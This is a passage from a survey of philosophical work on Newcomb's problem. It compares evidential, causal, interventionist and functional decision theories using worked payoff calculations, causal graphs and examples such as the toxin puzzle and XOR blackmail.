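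Some two-boxers might appeal to libertarian free will, the power to choose in a way that no earlier cause determines. Schwarz replies that philosophers disagree about whether this idea is coherent, and still more about whether ordinary humans have such a power. He thinks causal decision theorists can do without interventions, and he does not raise his objections in support of one-boxing.

### Choosing without intervening

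Compatibilists hold that a choice can be real and free even if earlier causes determine it. On their view, the chooser can still have something to decide when nothing outside the model sets her choice, though it may seem otherwise. Schwarz gives a practical reason to allow for such choices. Many decision theorists want to program artificial agents, and robots face decisions even though almost nobody thinks they have libertarian free will.

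The philosopher J. L. Mackie took the opposite view of Newcomb's problem, arguing that if the chooser's character fixes both her strategy and the contents of the box, it is pointless for her to ask what it would be reasonable to do. Stern sides with Michael Dummett, who replied that she may despair at the thought that a psychologist already knows her choice, but she still has to make it. Dummett contrasted her with a person whose decisions have no effect. If the closed box is empty, this person will be unable to take it alone, however hard she tries, and if it is full, she will be unable to take both. Asking what is reasonable really is pointless for this person, but the chooser in Newcomb's problem will take as many boxes as she decides to take.

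Stern concludes that a person has a decision to make as long as she does not know what she will do and believes that she will do whatever she decides. By deciding, she rules out a possibility that was open as far as she knew, even if the facts had already excluded it. He argues that ordinary decisions are like this too. It may already be true or false that you will phone a friend in five minutes, but you can still deliberate about whether to phone. The chooser would have nothing to decide only if she already knew what she would do, for example because she had learned a perfect predictor's forecast.

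Many two-boxers require more. Stern describes a version of the problem, due to Bas van Fraassen, in which the predictor foresees both what the chooser decides and whether she carries it out. Ellery Eells and James Joyce replied that a chooser in that position does not face a genuine decision problem.

If the chooser does have a decision to make but is not intervening, an evidential decision theorist will advise her to take one box. Her act is an ordinary effect of her disposition, so the theorist conditions on the act itself. She cannot leave the population whose choices the predictor reliably predicts.

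Two-boxers point out that someone who takes one box and finds the million must admit that she would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. Dummett accepted that she may be entitled to say so afterwards, but he considered it only a remark about how we use counterfactual sentences. Before she chooses, it is highly probable that she will get only $1,000 if she takes both boxes, and he thought she would be a fool to disregard this.

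A causal decision theorist can accept that the chooser is not intervening and still advise two-boxing. In *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow argues that predictability matters only to evidential decision theorists, because the dominance argument works whether or not anyone can foresee the choice. He therefore denies Glymour and Meek's claim that the two camps disagree about the nature of choice. If he is right, the case against treating the choice as an intervention defeats the attempt to reach two-boxing through EDT's rule but does not affect CDT's own rule.

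### When she can intervene, and when she cannot tell

Stern argues in *Decision and Intervention* (2019) that whether a choice can be treated as an intervention varies from one decision to another. In Newcomb's problem, it depends on why the predictor succeeds and why it errs.

Intervening is impossible if the predictor is right in every possible case, which a run of 100 correct predictions would not establish. If some omitted cause could set the choice, then in some possible case it would do so and the prediction would be wrong. A predictor that is right in every possible case therefore rules out such a cause. The chooser could have affected the outcome only through her earlier behaviour, by becoming someone the predictor would correctly recognise as a one-boxer.

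Even an imperfect predictor can rule out intervention. Stern imagines one that is right 95% of the time, with no hidden factor explaining its errors, so each individual choice has a 95% chance of matching its prediction. If the chooser could intervene, her choice would be independent of the prediction and would no longer have that chance of matching it. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $950,000 here and two-boxing is worth $51,000, and Stern thinks the chooser should follow EDT.

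The errors may also have a cause unrelated to her. In another of Stern's versions, the predictor is again right 95% of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. She does not control the air pressure, so she should be certain that she is not intervening.

Stern gives an example, separate from Newcomb's problem, of an agent who should be certain that she is intervening. Moriah wants yellowish skin for her Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more likely to be tired. Moriah knows that her iron level has no influence on her intention to colour her skin, so it would be irrational for her to abandon the costume for fear of fatigue.

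It is harder to give the chooser in Newcomb's problem the same certainty. Joyce defines the problem so that the chooser is certain her act matches an earlier brain state that is correlated with the prediction. Gallow points out that on this definition, a person who thinks she may be unpredictable is not facing Newcomb's problem.

The chooser should be unsure whether she is intervening if she knows that the predictor is right 95% of the time but cannot discover what explains its errors. Stern also describes a case in which she can assign this a definite probability. Of 100 choosers, ten have temporarily received libertarian free will, and none of them knows it. The predictor is right about the other 90 and, by luck, about five of the ten, so its accuracy is 95%. Each chooser should be 10% confident that she is intervening.

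### Averaging over the uncertainty

A natural rule for someone who is unsure is to work out the value of each act both ways and take a weighted average. Stern calls this "hybridized decision theory". If c is the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that she is intervening, the rule is:

Choose the a that maximises Σ [c × Pr(B=b | do(A=a)) + (1 − c) × Pr(B=b | A=a)] × V(a, b)

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time about people who do not intervene, and let m be the probability that the box is full if she does intervene. Then:

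Value of one-boxing = c × m × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × $990,000

Value of two-boxing = c × (m × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − c) × $11,000

The terms with m are the same on both lines and cancel. Two-boxing gains $1,000 if she intervenes, and one-boxing gains $979,000 if she does not. One-boxing is therefore better whenever (1 − c) × 979,000 is greater than c × 1,000, which means whenever c is below 979/980, or about 0.999. For a predictor with 95% accuracy, Stern finds a threshold of 899/900. It stays high even for much weaker predictors:

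| Accuracy when she does not intervene | One-boxing is better if c is below |
|---|---|
| 99% | 979/980 (about 0.999) |
| 95% | 899/900 (about 0.999) |
| 60% | 199/200 (0.995) |
| 51% | 19/20 (0.95) |

The calculation assumes that the chooser values money in proportion to its amount, that the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, and that c is the same whichever act she is considering. It also assumes that an intervention to one-box and an intervention to two-box leave her equally confident that the box is full. The correlations Schwarz describes between interventions and outcomes would make that last assumption false. A two-boxer who holds that only genuine choices count will also refuse to take the average.

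The threshold is so high largely because the visible box contains only $1,000. If it held $500,000, one-boxing against a 99% predictor would be better only if c were below about 0.49. A chooser who is at most 2% confident that she is intervening would still take one box.

The accuracy in the formula must be the accuracy about people who do not intervene. If she uses the overall record, she counts the errors due to interventions twice. In the case of the 100 choosers, the predictor is always right about the 90 who do not intervene. Suppose that the box is full for half of those who do. The average is then:

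Value of one-boxing = 0.1 × $500,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

Value of two-boxing = 0.1 × $501,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $51,000

EDT gives the same figures if she conditions on her act with a 95% predictor. As long as c does not depend on the act, the average is EDT applied to everything she believes, including her belief that she may be intervening. Stern mentions a related difficulty in a footnote. Both sets of probabilities in the formula are supposed to be the agent's own credences, but someone who is unsure whether she is intervening still seems sure what her credences are.

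### Different ways of failing to intervene

Stern rejects the average mainly because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. He extends Moriah's story to show this. Some children are obsessed with Halloween, and the obsession makes them more likely both to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised at school. Their skin colour does not cause the ostracism. Moriah does not want to be ostracised and does not know whether she has the obsession.

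She now has reason to doubt that she is intervening, because the obsession may have caused her intention to colour her skin. But she is still certain that her iron level did not cause it. The averaging rule cannot take account of this difference, because it conditions on yellowish skin for the possibility that she is not intervening, and yellowish skin is evidence of both the obsession and iron deficiency.

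Suppose the probability of fatigue is 0.1 in general and 0.4 among people with yellowish skin, and Moriah is 50% confident that she is intervening. If she colours her skin, the rule sets her probability of fatigue at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. It should remain at 0.1, because she knows that a lack of iron did not cause her intention.

Stern's replacement, generalized interventionist decision theory (GIDT), adds the agent's intention to the graph as a separate variable. She lists the causal hypotheses that she takes seriously. Each hypothesis, K, combines a causal graph with the chances of its variables, and the graph includes whatever influences her intention. Stern's formula is:

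Choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(K) × V(intend a, K)

Here V(intend a, K) is the value she expects from intending a if K is true. She calculates it for each hypothesis by ordinary conditioning on the intention, then averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by how probable she thinks it is. His earlier rule had the same form but used do(A=a) in place of the intention, so it applied only to agents who were certain they were intervening.

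Moriah gives some weight to a graph in which the obsession influences her intention and some to a graph in which nothing does, but none to one in which iron deficiency does. Her intention can therefore raise her probability of ostracism while her probability of fatigue stays at 0.1. Gallow describes the rule as a hybrid of EDT and CDT. It uses the evidence an act provides about the facts within a causal hypothesis, as EDT does, but ignores the evidence about which hypothesis is true, as CDT does.

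In the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, GIDT agrees with the average. If the chooser considers one hypothesis in which her disposition influences her intention and another in which it does not, she should take one box unless c exceeds about 0.999. This result requires hypotheses that leave the contents of the box to chance. If she used one hypothesis for a full box and another for an empty one, as Lewis did, two-boxing would be $1,000 better under each, so GIDT would recommend it.

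### The button and the cigarette

Stern supports his rule with an example that the philosopher Andy Egan devised against CDT. A woman can push a button that will kill all psychopaths. She would like them dead, provided she is not one of them, and she believes that only a psychopath would push the button. If pushing it is an intervention, it gives her no evidence about whether she is a psychopath, so she should push if she thinks she probably isn't one. Most philosophers think she should not push. GIDT gives the same verdict, because she is certain that the condition that causes psychopathy would also cause her intention to push. Stern thinks the verdict would probably be the same even if 1% of those who push had libertarian free will and she might be one of them.

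Stern's GIDT fits less well with common opinion about smoking. In Schwarz's smoking example, a person's genes are the common cause of smoking and lung cancer, a hypothesis the statistician R. A. Fisher entertained. Almost all philosophers agree that if this were true, people who enjoy smoking should smoke. Under GIDT, the risk of cancer still counts against smoking unless the smoker is certain that her genes don't influence her intention. Stern accepts this and thinks such certainty would be unreasonable. Similarly, if the gene in Nozick's example might influence the man's intention, GIDT counts an intention to become a scholar as evidence that he will die young. Nozick rejected this kind of reasoning.

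Stern has to explain why people judge the button and the cigarette so differently. He suggests that we assume by default that our decisions are interventions. Even with this assumption, the woman with the button has to ask how likely she is to be a psychopath, and that question may lead her to notice that pushing would be evidence that she is one. With the same assumption, the smoker finds that smoking is better whether or not she has the gene, so nothing prompts her to ask whether her choice is evidence that she has it. Stern offers this as one possible explanation and cites no experiments to support it. Arif Ahmed has argued instead that our intuition about the button is mistaken and that the woman has reason to push it.

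## The view that causal reasoning needs no intervention

Many causal decision theorists take both boxes without claiming that the choice is uncaused. They can accept that the chooser's disposition produces her act and that the predictor has read that disposition correctly. On their view, deleting the arrow from C to A is a way of supposing an act to compare it with the alternatives, not a description of how anyone comes to perform it.

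The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains this kind of supposition with Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons. If we suppose that the attempts did succeed in 1944, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using the weapons, because we know he never used any. This supposition is indicative, and conditional probabilities measure it. If we ask instead what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded, we keep the earlier history as it was and conclude that he would probably have used the weapons. This supposition is subjunctive. EDT evaluates acts on indicative suppositions, and CDT evaluates them on subjunctive ones.

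Philosophers developed this approach before anyone brought causal graphs into decision theory. Armendt counts four versions, one by Allan Gibbard and William Harper and one each by Brian Skyrms, Howard Sobel and David Lewis. He finds them very much alike in spirit but thinks their differences matter philosophically. Lewis suggested in *Causal decision theory* (1981) that the versions "have more in common than meets the eye".

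### Averaging over dependency hypotheses

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong if the agent divides up the possibilities in the wrong way. The textbook chapter has a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam, with these utilities:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, but the student would be foolish to stop there, because studying affects whether she passes. Lewis's remedy is to replace the columns with dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies how everything the agent cares about depends causally on what she does. Three are enough here: she would pass either way, she would pass only if she studied, or she would fail either way. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If studying never makes anyone fail, the three hypotheses have probabilities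 of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1:

Value of studying = 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

Value of not studying = 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study. The general rule, which Skyrms also reached in a slightly different form, is:

Choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(K) × V(a, K)

The sum runs over the dependency hypotheses, and V(a, K) is the value of doing a if K is true. The weights Pr(K) are unconditional, so they are the same for every act. This is reasonable only if the agent cannot influence which hypothesis is true, and Stern quotes Lewis's proof that she cannot. If she could, a full account of what depends on her acts would have to include this influence. But that account would be correct whatever she did, so it would be the true dependency hypothesis, and she would have no influence over it.

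In Newcomb's problem the two columns of the payoff table are already dependency hypotheses, because nothing the chooser does now can fill or empty the box. Let q be her probability that it is full:

Value of one-boxing = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0

Value of two-boxing = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better under each hypothesis, and so also on average, whatever q is. The calculation does not delete an arrow from a causal graph or assume an intervention. The chooser can even condition on her act in the ordinary way within each hypothesis. Once she supposes that the box is full, for example, she learns nothing more about its contents from how many boxes she takes.

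An evidential decision theorist could use the same two hypotheses but would weight them by Pr(K | A=a). The causal theorist can reject those weights without a view on what caused her choice.

### The nearest world in which she acts

An older version of CDT uses conditionals. Stalnaker (1972), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed weighting each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, an article first published in 1978, developed the proposal. They start from the idea that somebody weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she did it. Their rule is:

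Choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(if I did a, the outcome would be o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of the outcome. "If I took only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the box is full, so its probability is q. "If I took both, I would get $1,001,000" is true in the same circumstances. The rule therefore gives the same values as Lewis's, with two-boxing worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

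A one-boxer may read the conditionals differently and say that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the box would be full. Philosophers call this backtracking, because the reasoning goes from the supposed event back to its causes. People sometimes talk this way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone known to be obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. We may say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight.

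Lewis's theory of conditionals offers a way to rule out backtracking. According to his summary in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, we should consider the possible worlds most similar overall to ours in which the supposition is true. These worlds must also differ from ours in other respects, since no two worlds differ in only one. Lewis later ranked the kinds of similarity that count. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by maximizing the region in which particular facts match exactly, and then by avoiding small, local violations of law.

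Suppose the chooser in fact takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. In the nearest world in which she takes one, everything matches our world until shortly before she chooses, including the empty box. A small local violation of law then changes what she does. (This feature causes trouble over bets on the laws themselves, as Schwarz points out.)

Pearl's surgery on a graph departs from the actual world in much the same way. It suspends A's dependence on C, gives A a new value, and leaves everything that A does not cause unchanged. But Lewis hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, whereas a causal modeller derives the counterfactuals from causal facts. The philosopher James Woodward, who prefers to start with causation, complains that it is unclear why anyone would judge similarity by Lewis's ranking.

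The two methods also differ in their logic. In an example of Pearl's, two executioners fire if and only if their captain signals, and either shot would kill the prisoner. Suppose the captain signals and both fire. If we set one executioner to fire, his shot no longer depends on the signal, so it is true that if he had fired, the prisoner would have died even without a signal. He did fire. But in the original model, without a signal nobody would have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Rachel Briggs showed that conditionals nested in this way violate modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories both keep that rule. Comparing taking one box with taking both requires no nested conditionals, so this difference does not affect Newcomb's problem.

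Other critics object to using counterfactuals in decision theory at all. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that under a plausible interpretation Gibbard and Harper's theory agrees with EDT. Ellery Eells thought that even if the conditionals give the right answers, they do so for the wrong reason. For a smoker who believes that only a gene causes cancer, the relevant fact is that she can't influence her genes, and she can see this without an opinion on which theory of conditionals is correct.

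### Imaging and conditioning

Lewis also described what subjunctive supposition does to a whole set of probabilities. Conditioning on an act discards the worlds in which the agent does not perform it and scales up the rest. Imaging discards nothing. It moves the probability of each world to the nearest world in which she performs the act. In the worked example, supposing that she takes one box gives:

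| Disposition | Opaque box | Original probability | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| One-boxing | Empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Two-boxing | Full | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Two-boxing | Empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

In the last two rows, imaging changes the act but leaves the disposition and the contents of the box unchanged. The probability of a full box is 0.99 after conditioning and 0.5 after either imaging or do(A=1).

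Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, shows why imaging matches surgery. In his models, equations determine each variable from its causes, and no variable causes itself through a loop. A context is a full setting of the variables that have no causes in the model, and each context leads to exactly one world. Surgery changes which world a context leads to but not how probable the context is. The context's probability therefore moves from the world it led to before the surgery to the world it leads to afterwards, which is imaging.

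Huber goes on to argue that imaging is itself a kind of conditioning. In one version of the argument, Huber conditions on the act together with the context and then averages over the contexts:

Pr(B=b | do(A=a)) = Σ Pr(B=b | A=a, context u) × Pr(u)

This has the form of Lewis's rule, with the same unconditional weights but with contexts in place of dependency hypotheses. In the worked example, nobody with the two-boxing disposition ever takes one box, so conditioning on both that disposition and taking one box would mean dividing by zero. Huber recognises that such cases arise and notes that the model's equations can supply the missing values.

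The other version conditions on a single proposition, which is true in exactly the worlds that the altered model allows. Huber gives some probability even to worlds that violate the original equations, which avoids dividing by zero. His proof assumes that conditioning on the intervention leaves the probability of each context unchanged. An agent's beliefs may violate this assumption, as in Schwarz's case, where an intervention raised the probability of an unrelated outcome from 0.5 to 0.82.

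Huber concludes that CDT, as Glymour and Meek understand it, is a form of EDT. An agent should condition on all her evidence, which normally includes the fact that she brings the act about herself. If bringing an act about means cutting it off from its usual causes, the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem disputes that she does this. A two-boxer who treats surgery as a form of supposition can use the result about imaging without accepting Huber's conclusion.

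### Causal models as dependency hypotheses

Lewis's dependency hypotheses are so detailed that, as James Joyce objected, nobody could consider them when making an ordinary decision. Stern responded in 2017 with interventionist decision theory, which uses causal models as the hypotheses, as his later GIDT does. An agent who takes two graphs seriously, with two possible sets of chances for each, has four hypotheses to consider. She can leave most of the world out of them, provided that she includes every common cause of any two variables in the graph. The rule is:

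Choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(K) × V(do(A=a), K)

Pearl's formula, by contrast, uses the agent's overall probability for each outcome given the intervention, and Stern objects that this includes spurious correlations like the one in Schwarz's smoking example. Stern's rule excludes them because the weights Pr(K) do not vary with the act. In the smoking example, each hypothesis gives the outcome the same chance whether or not the agent intervenes, so the outcome's average chance is 0.5 for both acts. Stern also thinks the rule answers Eells, because the agent reasons directly from causal facts to a decision.

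A referee of Stern's article pointed out that Lewis reaches the causal verdict in one step, by choosing the right hypotheses, while Stern needs a second step, the intervention. Stern replied that causal models have proved useful elsewhere, that they suit decisions about small parts of the world, and that the intervention makes clear what the two camps disagree about.

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz argued that the intervention is redundant. The chooser considers two causal models with the same graph. In one, it is certain that the predictor predicted one-boxing, and in the other, that he predicted two-boxing. Schwarz thought it natural to say that the contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance by the time she decides. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better under each model, even if she replaces do(A=a) with ordinary conditioning on A=a. She therefore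 doesn't have to ask whether an intervention is available, or whether a muscle twitch would count as one. The result is more or less the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the hypotheses.

### When the contents have probability 1

Stern persuaded Schwarz in conversation that the repair was not so easy. The difficulty comes from the Minimality Condition, which many researchers treat as an axiom of causal modelling. It rules out any graph that would still satisfy the Causal Markov Condition if we deleted one of its arrows.

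If the opaque box is certainly empty, its probability of being empty is 1, and presumably remains 1 whatever we learn about the causes of its contents. The contents are therefore independent of the prediction, and the arrow from P to B is superfluous. But the story says that the prediction determines what goes into the box, so the arrow should be there.

In *IDT again*, Schwarz considers keeping the arrow by insisting that the contents still depend on the prediction, even though an empty box has probability 1. The chooser's act would then seem to matter too. One-boxing would make a prediction of one-boxing more probable, and so a full box more probable, and the correlation that the two hypotheses were meant to remove would return inside one of them. To prevent this, a prediction of one-boxing would have to make one-boxing probable, while one-boxing left a prediction of one-boxing improbable.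 Schwarz does not find this entirely unreasonable. However, this one-way dependence builds causal direction into the conditional probabilities themselves, which orthodox causal models do not do, and it would then be no surprise that the theory gave causal advice.

Under Stern's rule, the chooser also can't avoid superfluous arrows by leaving the disposition, the prediction and the box out of the graph, so that only her act and her payoff remain. The rule requires her to include her disposition because it is a common cause of the act and the payoff.

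Schwarz concludes that an orthodox modeller arguably has to represent Newcomb's problem with a single hypothesis, at least if the predictor's success rate is known. Averaging over hypotheses then makes no difference, and conditioning on the act gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as in EDT. Putting do(A=a) back into the formula restores the recommendation to two-box only if the chooser's decision can be an intervention, which Schwarz doubts. He now suspects that every way of formulating a decision theory with causal models will sometimes recommend acting on a mere correlation.

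This retraction is a smaller problem for Lewis than for Stern. Huber observes that what both theories recommend depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, and here moving from two hypotheses to one reverses the recommendation. Lewis has a reason to insist on two. A dependency hypothesis must specify how everything the chooser cares about depends on her act, and one that leaves the contents of the box open does not specify how much she would get. His theory does not require the hypotheses to satisfy the axioms of causal modelling. A two-boxer may instead keep the single graph and interpret do(A=a) as imaging, which does not require a corresponding event in the world. Either way, she gives up Glymour and Meek's hope of justifying two-boxing with a rule that one-boxers already accept.

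### Why act on this supposition?

An evidential decision theorist can accept this arithmetic and still ask why it should guide anyone's choice. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditionals do not backtrack. But this stipulation gives no one a reason to base a choice on those conditionals, especially someone who expects $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both. CDT also implies that a rational person may knowingly choose one act even though she would have been happier to learn that she was going to choose the other.

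Two-boxers reply that the purpose of choosing is to bring about good results, not to receive good news. They do not think two-boxing is wrong just because one-boxers end up richer. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares the problem to a pair of buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". Anyone who presses the button that matches her hair gets a million if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" becomes a millionaire, but a dark-haired person has no reason to press it, since she was never offered the million. EDT also gives her no reason to press it, because she already knows her hair colour and pressing "blonde" would not be evidence of a different one. In Newcomb's problem, however, the chooser does not know which offer she has, and her act is evidence about it.

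A better argument for two-boxing involves a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, the friend will advise the chooser to take both boxes. The chooser already knows this, so it seems that she should take both without waiting for the advice. If an evidential decision theorist knew the contents, she would take both boxes, which would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. She would therefore pay $500 to keep the contents secret, although learning them cannot remove any money from the box.

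The one-boxer can reply that the student reasoned the same way when she found that not studying was better whether she passed or failed. Both camps think the student was wrong, but they explain her mistake differently. The two-boxer says that passing depends causally on studying, while the one-boxer says that studying makes passing more probable. Both are true of the exam, so the exam example does not help decide between the two explanations.

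Nozick's choice between scholarship and baseball distinguishes the two explanations, and his verdict on it favours the two-boxer. Defenders of EDT, including Eells and Price, often answer such cases by appealing to self-knowledge. If the man already feels drawn to scholarship, EDT also lets him become a scholar, so his case no longer counts against it.

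## The view that the intervention belongs on the decision procedure

Intervening on the act with do(A=a) leaves the prediction unchanged, so it favours two-boxing. A modeller can instead intervene on the chooser's decision procedure, a variable further up the graph that influences both the act and the prediction. The chooser then asks what her procedure should output, and she treats the prediction as varying with the answer. She takes one box, although she uses the same do-operator as the causal decision theorist who takes two.

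### Setting each variable in turn

The do-operator applies to any variable in a causal graph. Setting the disposition C in the worked example leaves both chains in the graph intact. The box is full with probability 0.99 under do(C=1) and 0.01 under do(C=2), so the values are the same as when we condition on the act A.

Intervening on a variable that comes before the act may still leave the prediction unchanged. Let D be the chooser's state of mind when she decides, with an arrow from C to D and another from D to A. If the predictor reads C, setting D cuts D off from C and doesn't change the prediction, so two-boxing is still $1,000 better. If the predictor reads D itself, setting D changes the prediction too.

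| Variable set | Value if set to one-boxing | Value if set to two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Act (A) | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| State of mind (D), predictor reads C | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| State of mind (D), predictor reads D | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Disposition (C) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Prediction (P) | $1,000,500 | $500 |

The row for the prediction shows that we cannot work out which variable to set from the arithmetic alone. Setting the prediction to one-boxing fills the box for everybody, and the half who are disposed to two-box collect another $1,000. But nobody thinks the chooser should evaluate her options this way, because the prediction is not up to her. Anyone who wants her to set C or D needs an argument that that variable is up to her.

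The figures for setting C match those of EDT only because A always follows C. Suppose that one person in twenty, of either disposition, does the opposite of what she is disposed to do. The values are then:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting C | $990,050 | $10,950 |
| Conditioning on A | $941,000 | $60,000 |

When agents can slip, an EDT agent treats taking one box as weaker evidence that the opaque box is full, since she may be a two-boxer who has slipped. Under do(C=1), her disposition to take one box is fixed, so the only effect of slipping and taking both is to add $1,000.

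### The toxin puzzle and Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the usual explanation that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find that answer self-pitying.

His best illustration is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. This evening a scientist asks you to form the intention to drink, at noon tomorrow, a toxin that will make you feel awful for a few hours but has no after-effects. You will get $10,000 if you have formed the intention by midnight, which the scientist checks with a mind-reading "cerebroscope". The reward does not depend on whether you actually drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this now, so it seems that you cannot honestly form the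 intention.

An ordinary decision graph of this story contains the drinking, the sickness, the cerebroscope reading and the reward, but not the intention. Spohn adds a variable for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead her to an intention, and calls the result a reflexive graph. If she makes up her mind only at noon, her decision situation comes after the reading and affects only whether she drinks, so she should not drink. If she makes up her mind before midnight, her decision situation causes both the reading and the drinking. In that case she should decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth more to her than a few hours of sickness.

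The scientist asked for the early decision. Spohn understands deciding strictly, so that a person who has decided also intends to keep to her decision and refuses to reconsider it. At noon she walks in and empties the glass without further thought. If she expected to reconsider at noon, she would not yet have decided.

Eells defends two-boxing by appealing to the agent's self-knowledge. His defence relies on a similar graph of Newcomb's problem, in which some unknown common cause influences both the prediction and the decision situation. Spohn proposes instead that the decision situation is itself the common cause, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. If the agent's decision influences the prediction, she should decide to take one box.

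Spohn denies that this is EDT. In the smoking case, where a gene causes the cancer, he agrees with other causal theorists that a person who wants to smoke should do so. He also imagines a variant in which the desire itself causes cancer, but not through smoking. Knowing this, a rational person would not want to smoke and so would not smoke. Spohn lets a correlation count only when the agent's own decision situation is the common cause that produces it.

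Spohn still has to explain how an ordinary graph, without the decision situation D, can represent the same problem. Removing D leaves the act A and the prediction P correlated, with no common cause to explain why. The standard method adds an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one, here from P to A. But Spohn also holds that acts have no causes in an ordinary decision graph, so he would have to delete this arrow, and the chooser would take both boxes. He therefore changes the method so that the new arrow always starts from the act, even if it points backwards in time. This "shadow arrow", as he calls it, represents the missing common cause and does not mean that the act influences the past.

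Spohn makes this change because he thinks it should not matter when an effect occurs. If the decision situation had an effect after the act, the standard method would draw and keep an arrow from the act to that effect. An effect before the act has the same causal relation to the decision, so he thinks the graph should treat it the same way.

A two-boxer can agree that timing should not matter and drop the arrow in both cases, since the act does not cause the effect in either. Applying Pearl's do(A=a) to the graph with D still in it gives this result. The shadow arrow therefore depends on Spohn's further claim that the agent is evaluating her decision, with all its effects, and not just the movement of her hand.

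### Setting the output of a function

Spohn's decision situation is a state of the agent at a particular time. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence, proposed intervening on something more abstract, the computation the agent is carrying out. The agent chooses as if she were setting the result of that computation everywhere it takes place.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat one of his arguments for distinguishing Newcomb's problem from the smoking case. A CDT agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes his forecast will do so, because this makes the million more likely. She will decline to bind herself not to smoke, because smoking does not affect her health in that case. The predictor and the gene therefore differ even by CDT's own standard.

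Yudkowsky and Soares developed this idea into functional decision theory (FDT), and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The theory treats the agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input. The predictor's model of the agent gives the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator makes the other display 7336, but both displays depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

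Let F be the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows to both A and P. FDT's rule for Newcomb's problem is:

Choose the a that maximises Σ Pr(B=b | do(F=a)) × V(a, b)

The values are the same as for setting C, so she should take one box. In the smoking case there is no arrow from F to the cancer, because the cancer does not depend on a representation of the agent's reasoning. An agent who enjoys smoking should therefore smoke.

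FDT and EDT also differ in XOR blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she would not. The letter explains all this. Once she has it, paying is proof that the house is sound, so EDT implies that she should pay. But if she is disposed to pay, she loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound, without making termites any less likely. FDT implies that she should refuse, because changing F changes when the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. CDT also implies that she should refuse.

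FDT departs from both rivals when the agent can see the prediction's result. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are open to view, and the predictor puts in the million only if he forecasts that the agent will take one box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and both CDT and EDT tell her to do so. FDT tells her to evaluate her function's output for the input "full box", without assuming that she will receive that input. If she takes both boxes whenever the million is missing, the values are:

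One-boxing on seeing the million = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two-boxing on seeing the million = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see that the million is there.

### Decision rules as variables

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, specify the upstream variable more precisely. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has a "mechanism" variable that determines how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule, R, which assigns an act to each observation she might make. R takes the place of her disposition and influences both her choice and the mechanism of the prediction.

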